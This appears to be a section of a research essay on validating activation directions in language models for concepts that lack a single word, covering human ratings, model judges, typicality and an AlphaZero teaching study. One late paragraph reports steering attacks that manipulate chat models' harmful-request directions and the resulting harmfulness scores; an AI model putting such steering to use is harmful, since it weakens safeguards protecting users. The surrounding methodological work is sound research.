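### Words that exist in only one language

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments have a simple English description, so we learn little from them about how the methods work when English has no word. Concepts from other languages can be better test cases. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and can mix love with hate. Each takes a phrase to express in English, but speakers of Dutch or Korean already know how to use the word.

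Finding such lexical gaps usually takes a lot of work by bilingual experts. The nearest-neighbour measurements by Jung and colleagues could reduce this work. They put each Korean or English emotion adjective into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent, and recorded how language models trained only on these two languages represented it. They then scored the match between each word x and its nearest neighbour y in the other language as

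similarity = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. If the cosine is 0.6 and the two averages are 0.5 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.3. If y is close to many words and has an average of 0.55, the similarity falls to 0.15. The correction keeps a vague word like "bad" from passing as a good translation of everything.

Their data contained 19 Korean adjectives with no single-word English equivalent, 27 English ones with no Korean equivalent, and more than 200 translatable adjectives in each language. A classifier combined the similarities from several models and layers into a probability that a word has no translation. With a threshold of 0.5, it found 18 of the 19 Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged some words that do have translations. It missed "lovesick", perhaps because the models process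 it in pieces, and the Korean *gigomanjanghada*, which has two meanings, only one of which lacks an English equivalent. Because there are so few untranslatable words, the classifier's AUROC for each language has a standard error of roughly 0.06.

The method aligns two languages without a list of known translations, so researchers could apply it to any pair of word lists and have bilingual speakers check the candidates. So far, Jung and colleagues have tested it only on Korean and English emotion adjectives.

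These words are useful because they have a settled usage in another language but no single-word equivalent in English. A researcher could write English stories that show *jeong*, contrast them with stories about friendship or ordinary affection, and extract a direction. Korean speakers who read English could then judge whether the stories and the highest-scoring new texts show *jeong*.

Such words would also allow a stricter test of neologism learning. After training a new token on English answers that show *jeong*, a researcher could replace it with the Korean word and see whether the model's answers stay the same. Korean speakers could also judge the model's description of the token. Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Park, Ramamurthi and Terry tried this.

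The choice of word matters because a multilingual model may already connect *jeong* with English text about Korean culture. Less famous words are safer, and the classifier's probabilities would help in choosing them. If lacking a word makes a concept harder for a model to represent in English, directions should be less accurate for concepts that the classifier rates as more likely to lack an English word. Even a good result would not show how models handle a concept like confident prose that covers gaps, which may have no word in any language and so no speakers who already agree on how to use one.

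## Comparing the direction with what people mean

Korean speakers can judge whether a text shows *jeong*, but no comparable group or dictionary entry exists for confident prose that hides gaps in its reasoning. To test whether a direction matches what people mean, a researcher must first describe the concept to them, and people may interpret the same description differently.

Readers may interpret the word "covers" differently. Some will take it to mean that the writer knows about the gap and hides it. Others will count any text whose firm tone makes a gap hard to notice, even if the writer missed the gap too. Only the second group would count an honest student's overconfident proof. Readers also differ in what they can detect. A statistician may find a gap in a drug trial report that most people would consider sound. If raters disagree, the description may be ambiguous, and the researcher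 can rewrite it. Or the texts may be too difficult for the raters, and the researcher needs other texts or more expert raters.

### When models write the examples and judge the results

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges. Scherbakov and colleagues used models in nearly every step, from drafting the descriptions and writing the stories to judging the steered answers and the passages of real text found with the directions.

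This arrangement could hide a mistake that all the models share. For example, if language models treated a firm tone as the main sign of hidden gaps, the stories about hidden gaps would have a firm tone, and the direction would measure firmness. It would pick out firmly worded passages from the web, and the judge would accept them as examples of hidden gaps. Every score would be high, even though the direction couldn't distinguish a sound proof from a faulty one.

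Using a different model as the judge protects against one model's quirks, but capable models tend to resemble one another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared how dozens of open models arrange concepts relative to one another. The models that were good at naming a concept from its description had similar arrangements, while the weaker models' arrangements varied. Agreement between two good models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. The good models may agree because they are all close to the human arrangement, but only a comparison with people can show this.

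The prompt for judging passages also revealed the expected answer, because it labeled each passage as an example of the concept or of its antagonist and asked whether the label was right. A judge that tends to agree with the prompt would accept too many passages. To prevent this, a researcher could remove the labels, mix in passages with low readings, and ask whether each passage expresses the concept, its antagonist, or neither. The steering tests had a better safeguard because the judge also rated unsteered answers to the same prompts for the same target concept, so a generous judge would have raised both scores.

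In both tests, the judge's prompt included the description of the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues did this in the steering tests so that the judge would use their definition instead of its own interpretation of a short label. This is reasonable, and human raters would also need the description to judge a concept that no single word expresses. The circularity arises because only models interpret the description.

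A researcher can measure how far a model judge agrees with people by having people rate a sample of the same passages. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. If the judge and the people each accept half of the passages and make the same decision on 75% of them, chance alone would give 50%, so

kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

Whether 0.50 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. If two people also reach only 0.50, the judge does as well as another person would. The researcher needs to measure agreement on the concept in question, because a judge that agrees with people about formality and optimism may still do badly on hidden gaps, which an average over a thousand concepts would not reveal.

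Checking a feature against actual text can show that a plausible label is wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested features that came with written interpretations. One labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" responded to texts that fit its label, and strengthening it made the model's output sad whatever the tone of the input. But many features that looked similar in formal respects didn't fit their labels at all, either in the texts they responded to or in their effect on the output.

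### Concepts derived from descriptions

Studies that compare models with people have mostly used concepts with ordinary names. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing concepts without names, because they derived each concept from a description. They gave the model pairs of descriptions and words, followed by a new description without its word, and recorded the activation from which the model predicts the missing word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". Llama 3 70B predicted the correct word for 79.5% of the concepts with one example pair in the prompt, and for 89.4% with 24 pairs.

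When the model's only example paired the description in question with a meaningless label, it repeated the label. With more correct pairs for other concepts in the prompt, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just copying. Scrambling the word order of the descriptions affected the answers, so the model also used some of their structure, which a set of separate tokens lacks.

Xu and colleagues compared these activations with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are in meaning, and with their choices of the odd one out among pictures of three objects. They also compared them with the categories, such as animals and food, to which people had assigned the objects. The table compares the results with those from two older methods, one that gives each word a single vector and one that gives each sense of a word its own vector.

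| Comparison with people | Activations from descriptions | Word vectors | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out (same choice as people) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Assigning objects to categories (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The activations predicted which item people would choose as the odd one out 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and people differ so much in their choices that even a perfect model could reach only about 67.7%. The activations therefore covered 56% of the distance between guessing and this ceiling, compared with 30% for word vectors. The activations did worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which a model may not learn well from text alone.

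The most relevant test for fuzzy concepts uses graded ratings. Gabriel Grand and colleagues applied an earlier technique of this kind, semantic projection, to word vectors in 2022. To rank animals by size, they drew a line from the vectors for words like "small" to those for words like "large" and projected each animal's vector onto it. This method requires words for both ends of the scale and for every animal, so it can't test a concept that has no word.

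Xu and colleagues predicted similar ratings, such as how fast or how large various animals are, for 52 combinations of a category and a property. The predictions had a correlation above 0.5 with people's average ratings for 48 of the 52. The median correlation was 0.82, or 0.87 after correcting for noise in the human ratings. The predictions were least accurate for ranking clothes by age. These results show that a model's activations can contain information about degree that agrees closely with people's judgements, at least for familiar objects and properties.

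Each of these concepts had a known word, which the researchers needed to score the answers. A concept with no word raises another problem, because the method records the activation just as the model is about to name the concept. If no word fits, the model may be about to produce the nearest one, perhaps "bluster" or "glibness", and the activation may be closer to that word's meaning than the description is. Xu and colleagues add that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text, so even a close match with human ratings wouldn't show that the model uses the concept.

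### Membership and typicality

A direction can separate texts that belong to a concept from those that don't, yet rank them badly by how well they fit. Suppose that people rate robins 7, ducks 5 and penguins 3 as examples of birds, and rate three other animals 1. If a direction scores the three birds 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the other animals less than 2, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it ranks the birds in reverse order. A monitor for hidden gaps with a similar fault would give its strongest warnings about borderline texts.

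Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a milder version of this pattern. They digitised ratings from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They then clustered the items using representations from more than 40 models and scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. The highest score they highlight, 0.60, came from BERT-large, which is far smaller than most of the other models.

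The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine between an item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Agreement with the ratings was even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best than in the input embeddings.

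Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but largely miss their internal structure. However, the cosine between two words may be a poor measure of typicality, because spelling and grammar can interfere with it, as they do with word analogies. Xu and colleagues got much better agreement on graded properties using activations that the model computes from whole descriptions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because speed is a different property from typicality, but they suggest that the method matters a great deal. The typicality test is worth repeating with a difference in means for each category, to see whether concept directions also capture typicality poorly.

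The study could not test wordless concepts because its method compares items with a category name, which these concepts lack. But people can also grade the members of made-up categories, so a researcher can still collect typicality ratings for a wordless concept and compare them with the readings of its direction.

*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) looked at individual neurons instead of directions. It used a method from steering research to find the neurons responsible for a concept such as "cat", then used these neurons to work out how the model organises its concepts. This organisation agreed with human behavioural data about as well as people agree with one another, and better than word embeddings, sentence embeddings or sparse autoencoder features did. This is encouraging for methods that start from a chosen concept, though again the concepts had names.

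A direction can also match people's judgments of which concepts are similar and still be faulty. If a direction meant to represent hidden gaps responded only to a firm tone, it would still be close to the direction for overconfidence and far from the one for kindness, as people would expect. To detect the fault, a researcher would have to compare the direction's readings on particular texts with human ratings of the same texts.

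Some evidence suggests that researchers can recover what people mean by a concept without using its name. *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* reconstructed people's visual concepts from the words they used for visual stimuli, then repeated the analysis without any response that contained a concept's own name. The new reconstructions correlated with the originals at 0.85 on average, and at between 0.63 and 0.92 even for the ten most frequently used names. People's other responses evidently contained most of the information about each concept, but these concepts all have names, so the result does not test wordless ones.

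### Teaching a concept without naming it

Researchers can show people examples of a model's concept and test whether they have learned it, without giving it a name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play far better than any human. This is the experiment with four grandmasters that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite. AlphaZero is not a language model, but the method also uses directions in a network's activations.

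Schut and colleagues searched for directions corresponding to AlphaZero's plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. They preferred sparse directions, in which most of the numbers are zero. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn it from examples. For each direction, they then chose chess positions that showed it clearly and made them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

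Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles on each concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles on each concept. The percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
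| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If we treat the puzzles as independent, this improvement is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues note that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts, then solved the same final puzzles, would show how much of the improvement was specific to the concept.

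Results also varied by concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop and later exploited the weakness that the pawn move had created. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square where AlphaZero's bishop ended up, and called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it. This player solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept and two of the last four. For another concept, which involved playing for space while a pawn behind, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player had not learned the concept.

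In a similar experiment with a language model, people would see texts with high and low readings on a direction, without any description, and then sort new texts. Other groups would learn from texts sorted by a random direction or by word counts. If only the first group could sort the new texts well, the direction would represent a pattern that people can learn. That pattern might be a simple one, such as the frequent use of "clearly", so the new texts should cover other subjects and avoid the most typical words.

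People can learn a pattern without confirming that it is the intended one. In chess, a concept learned from AlphaZero's moves is worth learning even if nobody had it before, because AlphaZero wins. A text classifier has no independent measure of success like winning. To check whether the pattern matches the intended concept, a researcher could teach one group of people from the direction's examples, give another group only the description, and have both rate the same new texts. If their ratings agreed closely, the direction and the description would pick out much the same thing.

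### A study with human raters

The studies described above suggest how to test a direction for a wordless concept against human judgement. Raters would read a description of confident prose that hides gaps, along with clear examples and near misses, such as a correct proof written in a firm tone. The description would state whether the writer has to know about the gap for a text to count. The raters would then score 200 new texts from 0 (not an example at all) to 6 (a perfect example), without seeing the direction's readings.

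The researcher should use texts written by people, so that the test doesn't depend on how language models portray the concept, and choose subjects in which the raters can recognise a gap. The texts should cover all four combinations of tone and gaps and include plenty of borderline cases, because selecting only texts with very high or very low readings would inflate the correlation between readings and ratings. The researcher should also choose the layer in advance, since the best of 36 layers will look good partly by luck.

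All the numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose that six people rate each text and that the ratings of any two of them have a correlation of 0.40. Averaging over raters reduces the noise. The reliability of the average, which is the correlation we would expect with the average of six new raters, is

reliability = (6 × 0.40) / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 0.80

The direction's readings also contain noise, because another set of stories would have produced a slightly different direction. The researcher can extract two directions from separate sets of stories and compare their readings of the 200 texts. Suppose that this gives a reliability of 0.95. Even a direction for exactly the right concept could then be expected to reach a correlation of only √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87 with the average ratings. If the actual correlation is 0.60, correcting for the noise gives

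0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.69

This correlation is well below 1, so the direction and the raters don't measure quite the same thing. But a seventh rater would correlate at only about 0.57 with the average of the other six, so the direction would predict the group's judgement slightly better than a typical person does.

Researchers have to report the reliability along with the corrected figure, because the correction can make a poor study look good. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.30, a correlation of 0.37 would also correct to 0.69, even though the raters would hardly agree. Even with a reliability of 0.80, the raters may be split into two groups, for example if half of them require intent and half don't. The researcher should check whether people agree much better within such groups than between them.

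The next step is to compare the direction with that of the closest single word. This might be "glib", though the researcher should try several words and settle on one using other texts. Suppose that the direction for "glib" has a correlation of 0.50 with the ratings and 0.80 with the readings of the tested direction. The partial correlation shows how strongly the tested direction is still related to the ratings once we remove what both share with "glib":

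(0.60 − 0.50 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.20 / 0.52 = 0.38

The tested direction thus adds something to the word. In this example, the "glib" direction alone explains 25% of the variation in ratings, the tested direction alone explains 36%, and the two together explain 36.1%, so the word adds almost nothing to the tested direction.

With 200 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.50. With 30 texts, it would run from about 0.02 to 0.66, which is too wide to be very useful. Less obviously, noise in the word's direction can inflate the partial correlation. If that direction's readings had a reliability of only 0.70, correcting for this would reduce the partial correlation from 0.38 to 0.12, so most of the apparent advantage over the word would come from measuring the word badly. The researcher should therefore extract both directions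 with equal care and from the same number of stories.

Another group of people should rate the same texts for how glib they are. If both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.76, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. People would then barely distinguish the concept from glibness, so a single word would express it. A correlation of 0.52, which corrects to 0.65, would indicate that the description conveys something that "glib" doesn't.

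At a minimum, the direction's readings should match people's ratings better than those of random directions do. By chance, the correlation between 200 ratings and unrelated readings will usually be between −0.14 and 0.14. Readings from random directions may correlate more strongly with the ratings than this if the directions all respond to the length or formality of a text. Directions for unrelated concepts, extracted from the same kind of stories, are a stricter comparison.

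Experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues on attacks against chat models show why this control matters. They steered the models away from directions associated with harmful requests and measured how harmful the answers were. In Qwen3-8B, the average score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, but steering with random directions at the same strength produced a third of that reduction, lowering the score to 0.377. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions made almost no difference (0.332). Without the control, a reader would have credited the chosen directions with the whole reduction in both models.

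### Results that would count against the claim

In the study above, the following results, among others, would count against the claim that a direction represents a wordless concept.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters hardly agree, even after the researcher improves the description and the examples | People share no concept that the direction could match |
| Ratings for the concept and for "glib" are almost the same | The concept already has a word |
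| Random or unrelated directions predict the ratings equally well | The readings reflect general properties of the texts |
| The partial correlation is close to zero | The direction adds nothing to the one for "glib" |
| Word counts predict the ratings equally well | The direction may track only typical words |
| Readings are high for firm texts with and without gaps | The direction measures tone |
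| Readings separate clear cases but don't follow the ratings within each group | The direction captures membership but not degree |
| The correlation is high for machine-written texts and low for texts by people | The direction depends on how models portray the concept |

If the raters disagree or can't distinguish the concept from glibness, the problem lies with the concept or its description, and no direction could pass the test. The other results count against the direction tested, but the model might still represent the concept at another layer, or in a subspace or region that one direction can't capture. A researcher who tries these alternatives needs new texts for each round, because after enough attempts some direction will fit the original 200 ratings by luck.
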